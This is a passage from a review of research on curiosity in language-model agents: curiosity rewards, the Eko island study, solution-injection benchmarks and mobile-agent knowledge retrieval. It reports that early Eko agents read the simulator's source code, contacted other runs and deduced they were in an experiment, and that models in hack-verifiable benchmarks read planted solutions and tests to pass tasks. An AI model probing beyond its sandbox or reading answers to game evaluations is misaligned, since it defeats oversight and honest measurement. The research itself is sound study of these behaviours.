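The obstacle disappears when an action's result depends on the hidden rules but not on the current state. For example, a guess in Mastermind gets the same feedback whatever the player guessed before. In such cases, once the agent knows the rules, one result gives no information about the next, so the middle term is exactly zero. The last term still makes the summed reward too small in a short series of trials, but it vanishes as the series gets longer.

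Independent trials also make it possible to compute learning progress, which requires predicting an old event again with updated beliefs. A frozen model gets both its beliefs and the current state from the same history, so it generally can't return to the old state while keeping the new beliefs. When trials are independent, it only has to estimate how probable the same result would be if the agent repeated the action. On average, this reward overestimates the true information gain, while the summed reward underestimates it.

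WorldLLM avoids part of this difficulty by keeping its written hypotheses separate from the history. It can apply revised hypotheses to any past event, even in a game where actions change the state. Its learning-progress reward failed because the hypotheses rarely changed.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested their rewards in three environments with independent trials. Besides Mastermind, they had an agent estimate an unknown surface from 26 noisy measurements, with reliable and very noisy areas laid out like a checkerboard. Agents trained on surprisal measured the noisy squares and made worse estimates than agents that chose points at random. Their estimates got worse during training even as their reward rose. Agents trained on the summed reward or on learning progress did as well as agents trained directly on the quality of the final estimate.

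The third test was Alchemy, where the agent has five trials to work out how six potions transform 108 kinds of stone. All the curiosity rewards worked in the ordinary version. When one kind of stone gave random results, surprisal again did worse than random choice and the summed reward did best.

These results suggest that curiosity rewards from a frozen model are better suited to analysing data and choosing experiments than to acting in a changing world. Amayuelas and colleagues interpret the theorems the same way. Running a regression does not change the dataset, and Agarwal and colleagues note that experiments in AutoDiscovery do not affect later ones. A coding agent's commands, by contrast, change the files that its next command will use. It is still unclear how much the bias matters in practice, because none of the three experiments had a changing state.

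*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) offers some further support for this use in experiments. Its language model proposes competing explanations, and the system picks the experiments that best distinguish between them. On three benchmarks, it recovered the underlying mechanisms more often than earlier methods and with fewer experiments. All three benchmarks ran in simulators, which leave out most of the noise, failures and costs of a physical laboratory.

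### Where language models depart from the theory

The theorems assume an ideal predictor, and even the experiments used small networks trained on simulated examples of each environment. Language models violate several of the assumptions. Their probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so events assigned a 70% probability do not happen 70% of the time. Their predictions can depend on where an observation appears in the input, which should make no difference when trials are independent. GPT-4o's drop from 0.96 to 0.51 is a simple example of a model failing to combine evidence as the theory requires.

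Such errors affect the rewards differently. Surprisal adds the model's whole error to the reward, so an agent seeks out whatever the model predicts badly, even if it can't learn anything there. Rewards that compare two predictions from the same model partly cancel any error the two share. But computing the summed reward requires deleting an observation from the history, and an ordinary language model isn't trained to handle such gaps.

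Curiosity can also make the predictions less reliable. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their predictors on randomly chosen actions, but a curious agent seeks out places that random actions seldom reach. The predictors are then least accurate where the agent depends on them most. Training the predictor and the agent together might prevent this, but the reward would keep changing as the agent learned, which could make training unstable.

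## Eko: coding agents left on a simulated island without a task

WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery turned a frozen model's predictions into a reward that steered the search. In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT used no such reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, they gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island and somewhere to keep notes, but no task. Over thirty hours, it climbed, built things, ran experiments and made up games. Afterwards, it generally did better on three out of four new tasks than copies that had never been on the island.

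### The island and the instructions

The researchers called their agent Eko. In the main experiment they ran 13 copies, each using Claude Opus 4.7 inside the coding tool Claude Code. Extra software gave each copy a body, a memory and a loop that kept it running.

The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms. The tallest, the Spire, was 20 metres high, too high to reach by jumping from the platform beside it. If the rock landed hard enough, up to eight new cubes would appear. The designers added this rule to see whether agents would discover it. Eko received a text list of every object's position, size and colour, but no images. It had six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

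Every hour the software returned the objects to their starting positions and began a new session with an empty conversation. Only Eko's folder of files carried over. One file was a log of events, and another recorded what Eko had learned about the island. Each new session's prompt included all of the second file and a one-line summary of every event in the log.

Another file, SOUL.md, described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. Sessions opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the model stopped, it received an automatic reply: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

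Cloos and colleagues asked whether an agent without a task would become inactive or repetitive. They conclude that it does not, but they had introduced the hourly resets because agents without them became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The result therefore applies to an agent that is restarted every hour and asked to continue each time it stops.

### Curiosity without a curiosity reward

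Researchers had already produced play-like behaviour by training for it. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, from 2018, describes an agent that moved around and handled objects, driven by a curiosity signal, as it learned to predict the consequences of its actions. In Eko, no formula scores the agent's actions, and the model's weights never change. The agent keeps everything it learns in text files and small programs, rather like Voyager's library of skills.

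According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Norelli described the missing piece in AI as a machine that learns "without an external intelligent entity providing demonstration or rewards". The thirty hours on the island fit that description, but Claude had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and from Anthropic's training. Eko's sense of what is worth trying presumably comes from that earlier training and from the prompt.

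Because Eko has no reward, it can't get stuck maximising a badly chosen formula, as a surprise-seeking agent does in front of a noisy television. But the researchers also have no number they can use to check whether it is still learning, so they have to read its transcripts and notes or give it a test. The island had nothing like a noisy television, so it is unclear whether Eko would have ignored one.

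### Same start, different histories

Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and failed. In the second, it placed the rock below the Spire, stacked two cubes on top and jumped across from there. It then spelled its name with 31 cubes, many of which it had produced by throwing the rock. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. From hour 15 it mostly laid out patterns on the ground, a different one each hour, including a sundial, a hexagram and several constellations.

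Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, it used cubes to draw a figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It chose each new figure by reading its list of earlier ones and picking something not on it.

All 13 agents started with identical files on an identical island. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high. Cloos and colleagues did not isolate what caused the differences, but small ones are bound to arise when a language model's words are sampled partly at random and it acts in a world that runs in real time. The notes can then make these differences larger, because an agent that reads a list of drawings may make another, and one that reads that climbing is impossible has less reason to try.

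The themes were much more predictable than the individual histories. Nearly every agent discovered that throwing the rock produces cubes, and 12 of the 13 recorded how to get onto a platform by combining a jump with a move. Agent 9 lost the ring in the ocean and built a heart of cubes as a memorial. Agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube, then built a memorial from four cubes and walked to each compass point around it (Wright, 2026, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*).

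Some agents without a goal vary much less than Eko's. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, the software engineer and blogger changkun reports restarting coding agents many times without a goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and Codex always built a to-do app. The account is informal, but it suggests that an identical start doesn't by itself produce variety. Eko's agents had a physical world to respond to and notes that accumulated over thirty sessions.

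### Other models, and no curiosity file

The researchers ran several other groups to find out how much depended on the model and the prompt. A language-model judge found 682 episodes of play in the thirty-hour runs with the full prompt. Another judge scored ten-hour runs of the two smaller Claude models and compared them with the first ten hours of the Opus runs.

| Model | Agents | Hours | Result |
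|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 | about 38 episodes of play per agent |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no curiosity file, shorter prompt | 5 | 30 | no clear difference in the range of activities |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex | 5 | 30 | 15 episodes per agent; only one agent recorded building a tower |
| Kimi K2.6, in Kimi Code | 5 | 30 | about 22 episodes per agent; none recorded making a ground pattern |
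| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 10 | play scores between those of Haiku and Opus |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 10 | about a fifth of Opus's play scores |

The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents took up a much narrower range of activities than the Opus agents, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more time resting or editing files. The coding tool differed along with the model, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

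The gap between Opus and Haiku is also hard to interpret, because an agent's play score is the sum of its episode scores. An agent that did more would score higher even if each episode was no more playful.

The runs without the curiosity file are the most informative because they suggest that Opus didn't need a description of itself as curious. But the prompt still had some influence, since those agents kept the standard memory files, with instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows such instructions is likely to run experiments. The software also still prompted the agents to continue whenever they stopped.

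### Four tests after thirty hours

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave each of the 13 experienced agents one hour on a fresh copy of the island for each of four tasks. Another 13 agents with the same model but empty memory files took the same tests.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
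| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | no clear advantage; two agents managed only 4 cubes | every agent did better than 4 cubes |

The first task depends on knowing about the rock. Twelve cubes are enough for two five-cube towers, so building a third requires making more cubes. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as eight agents to two would appear by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence for a sample of 26, especially since the experienced agents also did better on two of the other tasks. For the tallest tower, Cloos and colleagues suggest agents could learn the necessary skills within the test hour.

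One inexperienced agent did discover the rock's effect during its test, but only because it explored after building two towers and concluding that this was the maximum. After moving the rock, it noticed an extra cube nearby. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, made enough cubes for three more towers, and rebuilt one that the impacts had knocked over.

The inexperienced agents are the only control group, so the tests show that thirty hours of experience and note-taking is better than none, but not that free exploration is better than practising assigned tasks. To find out, the researchers could have given a third group thirty hours of assigned building and climbing, with the same memory files, and then tested all three groups on tasks that none had practised. A group that acted at random, like the one in Keller and colleagues' comparison of curiosity rewards, would show how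 much the choice of activity mattered.

The tests are also a limited measure of adaptability because they set new tasks on the same island the agents had explored. Agent 9's instructions for climbing the Spire are ten steps with exact coordinates, which would be useless on another island. Its notes about how jumping and throwing work might help elsewhere, but the researchers didn't test this. They also designed the island with most of the useful techniques in mind, so an agent that discovered them was likely to do well.

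### Erasing a technique, and erasing a mistake

An agent's knowledge of the island is all stored as text, so the researchers could remove one piece of it and measure the effect. They took an experienced agent, deleted every mention of a technique or belief from its files, and tested the edited and original versions five times each on all four tasks.

Agent 2's notes explained how to make cubes with the rock. With that explanation deleted, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and two is all that the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups, because the two versions differed only in the deleted text.

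It is also close to the test of retained knowledge that Amayuelas and colleagues later proposed, and Eko passed it, at least in this case.

Memory could also make an agent worse. Agent 7 knew about the rock but was still one of the weakest tower builders in its group. Its notes contained the false claim that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this claim significantly increased the height of the tallest tower the agent built. The project's web page, also called *Is this Machine Playing?*, attributes a roughly tenfold drop in one agent's tower count to a false belief about placing blocks. The editing experiment doesn't establish an effect that large, because the significant improvement reported in the paper is in the height of the tallest tower.

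Agent 12 had a different kind of false note. It had recorded as "verified" that a jump raised its body by only about two centimetres, and added the advice "Climbing is a dead end", although other agents regularly jumped onto platforms. An agent that follows this advice won't make the attempts that would show it to be wrong, and Agent 12 stayed on the ground throughout its thirty hours and the tests.

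Agents could correct a mistake if they kept testing the idea behind it. In its twenty-second hour, Agent 10 recorded that it could juggle two blocks for ten cycles and built a monument to the achievement. It then tried fifty cycles and finished them in 2.4 seconds, which was impossible because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that its program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. It cancelled the record, added a longer wait, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and rewrote its instructions for juggling.

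The researchers suggest that agents could share their discoveries, because different agents made different mistakes. Sharing could expose an error like Agent 12's, but it could also spread one if the agents treated every shared note as verified. The notes also keep growing, because agents rarely delete anything. Since the full knowledge file goes into every new prompt, a much longer run would need a better way to decide what to keep.

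The editing experiments cover only three agents, which the researchers chose for what their notes contained. Five repeats show how reliably one set of notes affects performance, but not how often a typical agent's notes would help or hurt it.

### The throw that the designers didn't know about

The fourth task was to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing. The strongest possible throw straight up from the ground falls just short of the top. Six agents had discovered during free exploration that a block goes much higher if the agent throws it while jumping, a technique the researchers hadn't known about until this task.

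Agent 1, for example, had measured a standing throw that went 19.55 metres high. In its sixth hour it jumped, waited 0.20 seconds and threw the block upward. The agent expected the block to reach about 26 metres because of the jump's extra height, but it reached 32.24. The agent noted that it didn't fully understand the difference.

It first checked how high the jump itself carried a block. This corrected one of its earlier figures but left the difference unexplained. It then guessed that the block was picking up some of the body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from standing, even if it was released from a greater height. It wrote down this prediction, then threw the block 0.35 seconds after jumping. The block reached only 16.27 metres. If height alone had explained the first result, this throw would have gone higher than the standing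 one.

In the next hour the agent varied the timing. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Moment of the throw | Highest point of the block |
|---|---|
| Standing on the ground | 19.55 m |
| 0.10 seconds after jumping | 43.95 m |
| 0.20 seconds, first attempt | 32.24 m |
| 0.20 seconds, second attempt | 30.19 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 24.39 m |
| 0.35 seconds, on the way down | 16.27 m |

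The island's code confirms the explanation. Suppose an agent whose body is moving with velocity $\mathbf{b}$ throws an object at speed $s$ in direction $\mathbf{d}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing straight up, the object starts with velocity

$$\mathbf{v} = \min(s, 10)\,\mathbf{d} + 6\,\mathbf{u} + 0.35\,\mathbf{b}$$

The first term is the throw, limited to 10 metres per second, the second is a fixed upward boost, and the third is 35% of the body's velocity. A standing throw straight up therefore starts at 16 metres per second. If the body is rising at 20 metres per second, the throw starts at 23, and the block rises about twice as far above the point of release because height increases with the square of speed. If the body is falling at 10 metres per second, the throw starts at 12.5 and the block rises only about 60% as far as in a standing throw.

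Agent 1 worked out the rule but not the 35%. It also described a delay of 0.10 seconds as "OPTIMAL", although it hadn't tried a shorter one. Later it predicted that a jump-throw from a raised platform would reach about 54 metres, but the throw reached 62.03. Still, the agent had noticed an anomaly, proposed a cause, chosen a test that could have proved it wrong and used the answer in later work. This is a good example of acting in order to learn, which Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent, but a single episode that the researchers selected can't show how typical it is.

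Codex, running GPT-5.5, added the rule while writing the island's code. The human designers hadn't asked for it and didn't notice it. Six agents running a different company's model then found it by experiment. Anyone who had read the code closely could have predicted the technique, so it surprised the designers because they didn't fully know their own simulator.

The count of six includes only agents that explained that the block took on the body's speed and ran a test that ruled out extra height as the cause. Seven agents recorded the technique in their notes. The discoveries came between hours 5 and 23, and one agent suggested the right explanation in hour 6 but then abandoned it. None of the Sonnet or Haiku agents made the discovery, but they had only ten hours, and only three Opus agents had made it by then. The difference between three out of 13 and none out of 13 is too small to rank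 the models.

The throwing technique was also useful. When the researchers deleted it from Agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But without the note, the agent got more objects onto the Spire in the second task, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The note was accurate but led Agent 1 to use a worse method for that task.

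### The case for calling it play

Cloos and colleagues argue that Eko's behaviour meets four criteria from classic studies of play in people and animals:

- **Rules of its own.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set out to circle it by hopping from one to the next without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent turned a simple game of throw and catch into juggling over many hours, adding new heights, timing rules and objects.
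- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face. When the real time reached four o'clock, it stood in the four o'clock position as the hour hand.
- **Activity for its own sake.** Near the end of a session, Agent 1 took a walk through some scattered blocks because the reset was about to remove them.

They also argue that the agents were not just repeating examples from their training data, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that later improved their performance. They leave open whether Eko enjoys anything and don't identify what inside the model produces the behaviour.

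Other researchers are more cautious about calling this behavior play. *Media Monitor* reports that Gordon Burghardt, the psychologist whose criteria the paper uses, agrees that the work meets some of them, but that others want more evidence about cognition and motivation. In Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu objects that the models may be "trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans".

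The paper's argument about training data doesn't resolve Yiu's objection, because an agent imitating a curious castaway would also explore a new island, write down what it found and do better on later tests. The runs without the curiosity file address part of the objection, but the memorials, constellations and bowling look a lot like things the model learned from people. Phillip Isola, a co-author of the paper, accepts much of this. He describes Eko as an artifact that "learned from our culture" and says that it did not suddenly decide to play.

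The measurements of play also depend heavily on language models. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the activities of agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 5 scored the play of the three Claude models. As precautions, the researchers hid the models' names, required physical action as evidence, and told the judge that catalogued the episodes that finding none was acceptable. But the scoring judge could still favour behaviour that a Claude model easily recognises as play. Human ratings of a sample of the transcripts would help show whether it does. The tower counts and throw times don't have this problem, because they measure what happened on the island.

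### The researchers' safety caution

Cloos and colleagues propose a period of play as a kind of childhood for agents, before they start their assigned work. They warn that an agent that sets its own goals may be worse at following instructions, which could weaken human oversight. Training a model only to play more could upset the balance between setting goals and following instructions. They recommend developing play alongside existing safety methods, in a contained setting with extra monitoring. They say a car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise.

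Early runs illustrate the concern. Before the researchers isolated each agent from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined the island, and some found other runs in progress and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

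## Solution injection: agents that find useful information and ignore it

Several of Eko's agents, which had no task, stopped to investigate a block that flew higher than expected. Agents with a task often ignore far more useful discoveries. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to a task in the agent's surroundings, then counted how often the agent found it and how often it used it. They conclude that current agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

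### Discovery and interaction

The researchers modified three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench (fixes to Python projects), and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps such as Gmail and Spotify). In the first two, they added a file with a name such as solution.sh to the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, they added a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

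They defined two measures modeled on pass@k. Discovery@k is the probability that the file or command appears in the agent's terminal output in at least one of $k$ attempts. Interaction@k is the probability that the agent opens or runs it in at least one of $k$ attempts. Discovery is a weak requirement, since a directory listing that includes the file's name is enough, even if the agent ignores it.

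The table gives percentages for two models, with gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark and model | Discovery@1 | Interaction@1 | Interaction@10 | Pass@1, original benchmark | Pass@1, solution present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 82.5 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 80.0 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 67.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
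| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 32.2 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 63.3 | 62.3 |

The gap is largest on AppWorld. The notice appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the agent acted on it in only 0.53%, although it failed more than half its attempts. In one published run, the agent had to message friends who had no Venmo account. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, including "solution", then went straight to the phone app.

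Engländer and colleagues write that agents ignore discovered solutions in most trials. This is true of both models on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but not of GLM-4.7 on Terminal-Bench. There, GLM-4.7 used the solution in 63% of the runs where it found it, compared with 46% for gpt-oss-120b (interaction divided by discovery).

### Tools, reasoning and training data

Giving agents fewer tools made them more likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 17.4% of runs when its only tool was a command line, and in 11.3% when it also had a file editor. In a different scaffold, SWE-agent, adding the editor reduced the rate from 16.0% to 8.4%. Agents with the editor saw the file at least as often, so the drop came from what they did after seeing it.

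More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, interaction@1 for gpt-oss-120b rose from 11.1% at low reasoning to 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Discovery also rose, from 63.0% to 81.2%, but this accounts for only a small part of the increase in interaction@1. Making the model's output more random had almost no effect, which fits the argument of Amayuelas and colleagues that sampling is not curiosity.

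To study the effect of training data, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on examples of successful runs, one from a broad range of terminal tasks and the other only from AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld with the solution present, the narrowly trained version did better on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 44.2% against 34.5%. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version was slightly ahead, at 69.0% against 66.7%, and was more likely to have used the solution at least once (41.5% against 26.9%). This resembles the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes on maths problems.

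Familiarity with a kind of task, as well as broad training, seems to make agents more likely to use the solution. A third version, trained on software bugs, used it more often than the broadly trained one on SWE-Bench (21.5% against 14.8%) but slightly less often on Terminal-Bench (47.5% against 50.3%).

Engländer and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning suppresses curiosity is less certain. The training examples came from gpt-oss-120b, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful run for each task, which would tend to remove detours. Yet the broadly trained model used the solution in 50.3% of its Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37.1% for gpt-oss-120b. Without an interaction rate for Command A Reasoning before this training, we can't tell whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the rate.

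The researchers also tried to train the behaviour directly. They selected examples with curious first steps, removed and restored files partway through a run, and inserted misleading steps that the model had to recover from. None of these methods raised the interaction rate.

### Prompts to explore, and what the correlation means

Prompts were more effective. The table gives percentages for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, with ten attempts per task.

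| Addition to the basic prompt | Interaction@1 | Pass@1, original benchmark | Pass@10, original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Explore first | 29.3 | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| Explore first and be curious | 30.1 | 42.4 | 70.0 |
| Explore first and reflect after each command | 30.6 | 42.9 | 71.3 |
| Explore first and investigate every file | 37.1 | 44.5 | 67.5 |

The prompts that led to more interaction also had higher pass@1 on the original benchmark, where there was no solution to find. This suggests that exploring helps even when there is no planted answer. The pattern does not hold for pass@10, where the prompt with the most interaction came third.

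The result is a correlation across prompts, and it doesn't show that curiosity makes an agent more skilful. An instruction to investigate every file also leads the agent to read the task's own code and data, which would help it even if it ignored anything unexpected. The reasoning results have the same problem, because more reasoning improves performance on almost every task.

The tool experiments suggest the opposite. Removing gpt-oss-120b's editor in SWE-agent nearly doubled the interaction rate but cut pass@1 on the original SWE-Bench from 50.8% to 5.8%. So Engländer and colleagues' general claim that the most curious configurations also perform best holds for their prompts but not for their tools. To show that curiosity causes skill, they would need to change how an agent responds to unexpected observations while keeping its tools, reasoning and instructions the same. Their three training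 attempts could have tested this, but none worked.

### Inattention or restraint?

An agent might also avoid a posted solution because using it looks like cheating. If so, a low interaction rate would partly reflect good behaviour.

Engländer and colleagues also checked whether agents ignored the solutions because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning over the three turns after each discovery, in runs where the agent never used the solution. GLM-4.7 found no case of suspicion. A preference for solving the task independently, the category closest to restraint, accounted for at most 4.9% of these runs. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, though, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of them without using it.

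Two other details are evidence against restraint as the explanation. The main Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they found, so an agent that left solution.sh unopened was disobeying an instruction. And when the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, which no agent has reason to think is off limits, the interaction rate was 37.5%, practically unchanged. But a README is also a less obvious place to find the answer, which could have offset any increase from agents no longer holding back.

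If an agent doesn't mention something in its reasoning, that is also poor evidence that it didn't notice it. In *Beyond the Task*, Rahman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated home robot 24 household requests in a row and planted patterns that nobody mentioned, such as an arrow on the floor that usually pointed to the room with the requested item. When there was such a shortcut, GPT-6.1 Sol went to the right room first 23 percentage points more often, but it stated the pattern in only 7% of episodes. An agent could likewise notice a clue and decide not to use it without saying so.

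In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) come closest to controlling for restraint. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, used software to record every access to those files, and varied what the prompt said about such material. The table gives the share of runs in which newer models read the solution, and the share in which they accessed either the solution or the tests.

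| Model | Read the solution, no instruction | Accessed either, no instruction | Accessed either, told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 34.5% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 44.9% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 22.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 30.7% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 47.7% | 7.0% |

The files were equally visible in both conditions, so the drop must come from the instruction. Interaction therefore depends on both what an agent notices and what it thinks it is allowed to do. But the experiment doesn't show how many agents held back without the instruction. Roth and colleagues also didn't report a discovery rate, so their figures are not directly comparable with interaction@1.

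Their published runs include examples of both attitudes. After a vague warning about vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol decided to avoid leaked labels. Claude Opus 5, which had received no warning, read a test file containing a reference implementation, told the user, and offered to redo the work without it.

Whether an agent opens a solution also depends on how much it needs one, since an agent that expects to succeed has little reason to look at someone else's answer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted solutions in text games and found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution, while gpt-oss-120b read it in 11% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 56.3%. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) likewise found that nearly every newer coding model tested tried to recover the answer to hard tasks.

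A further test by Engländer and colleagues is hard to interpret for the same reason. When gpt-oss-120b came across the solution, they sent it a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant, and interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. They take this as evidence that the agent needed only a reminder to pay attention, but a message from the user may also have made using the file seem acceptable. Telling the agent at the start of the task that it may use anything it finds, without pointing to the solution, would help separate the two explanations.

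### Ignoring evidence when nobody would call it cheating

Restraint cannot explain every case, because agents also ignore information that they should use. In Rahman and colleagues' houses, some episodes included a growing hazard, such as a puddle spreading toward a power strip. Under standard conditions, the owner received only one warning in 60 episodes. Yet when the researchers showed the images in order without a task, all four models recognised every time that the hazard was growing. The models could recognise the danger but didn't use that ability while they were doing a task.

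When the first request also asked the robot to report any pattern or anything unusual, GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut in 53% of episodes. But all four models also reported more patterns that did not exist. Claude Opus 5.5 invented a pattern in 79% of the episodes that had none, up from 33%.

Agents also ignore evidence of their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs that went wrong, and in 68 of them (72%) the agent had received evidence against its mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), researchers questioned household agents at successive steps in 100 cases where the agents had neglected new feedback. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as they acted, and the feedback that followed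 barely weakened it. Both samples consist only of failures, so they show how agents ignore evidence but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The evidence supports inattention as the main reason gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 ignored the solutions, especially on SWE-Bench and AppWorld. The measure will be harder to interpret for newer models, because a model that leaves more solutions unopened might be either less attentive or more scrupulous. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by planting information that the user would obviously want the agent to use, such as a note that a software package is broken.

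It would also still measure something narrower than what the rest of the literature means by curiosity. A posted solution helps with the assigned task, so even an agent driven only by extrinsic reward would have good reason to open it.

### Looking up an unfamiliar app

One remedy is to have the software around the model detect when it lacks information and fetch it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents*, built such a system for agents that operate Android phones. Before each action, the model predicts a description of the next screen. After the action, it describes the screen that actually appeared. The system turns the word probabilities behind the two descriptions into distributions $P$ and $Q$ and measures the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

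$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With base-2 logarithms, this is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the model gives "menu" a probability of 0.8 and "form" 0.2 beforehand, and the reverse afterwards, the divergence is 0.28. The system adds a small term for words outside the model's top candidates, then keeps a weighted total for each app:

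$$U(\text{app}) = \sum_t \gamma_t \, \mathrm{JS}^*(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)$$

When the total passes a threshold, the system searches the app's documentation, its source code and records of earlier runs. It condenses the results into an "AppCard", which explains what the app's functions do, what inputs they need and which buttons trigger them. The system adds the card to the agent's prompt whenever a task involves that app.

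Li and colleagues tested this on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld.

| Model | Success without cards | Success with cards | Hard tasks solved, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, older scaffold | 63.0% | 69.0% | 5, then 7 with cards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer scaffold | 65.5% | 71.6% | 9, then 10 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 11, then 15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 61.2% | 60.3% | 10, then 6 |

GPT-5's score of 88.8% was the highest on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 1 October 2025. In one task, the agent had to copy expenses from a picture in Simple Gallery Pro into another app. It finished the task with cards, but without them it kept confusing Simple Gallery Pro with the phone's own gallery until it ran out of steps.

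The four comparisons show an average gain of 3.9 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an average of six, but that figure is true only of Gemini. With the cards, GPT-5 solved four more hard tasks and Grok solved four fewer. This may reflect a difference in how well they use the cards, or it may be chance, since the set has only 19 tasks.

The results also provide little evidence about the curiosity score itself, because Li and colleagues compared agents with and without cards. The improvement may come entirely from good documentation. A system that looked up every app in advance might do just as well, though it would make more searches. The score also has a mild noisy-TV problem, since an app with constantly changing advertisements could trigger an unnecessary search.

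The cards work around the problem that Engländer and colleagues found, because the agent doesn't have to notice that a useful document exists. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b solved 55.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks when the solution was in a nearby file and 76.3% when it was in the task prompt.

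## How the pairing makes behaviour harder or easier to predict

The same model could overlook a planted solution on one attempt at a task and open it on another, although it had received no reward for curiosity. This makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's unpredictability comes from curiosity, the pretrained model, or the combination of the two. It also matters which kind of unpredictability one means.

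### Four things called unpredictability

Agents that start out identical can have different histories, and they can find techniques that nobody foresaw. Rewards that work well separately can have side effects when combined. An agent can also pursue noise, or follow a pretrained model's poor estimate of what is interesting. Each of these outcomes has a different cause, and designers would need a different check to predict it.

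| What surprises the designers | Example | What could reveal it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents do different things | Eko's 13 agents on the island | Many repeated runs |
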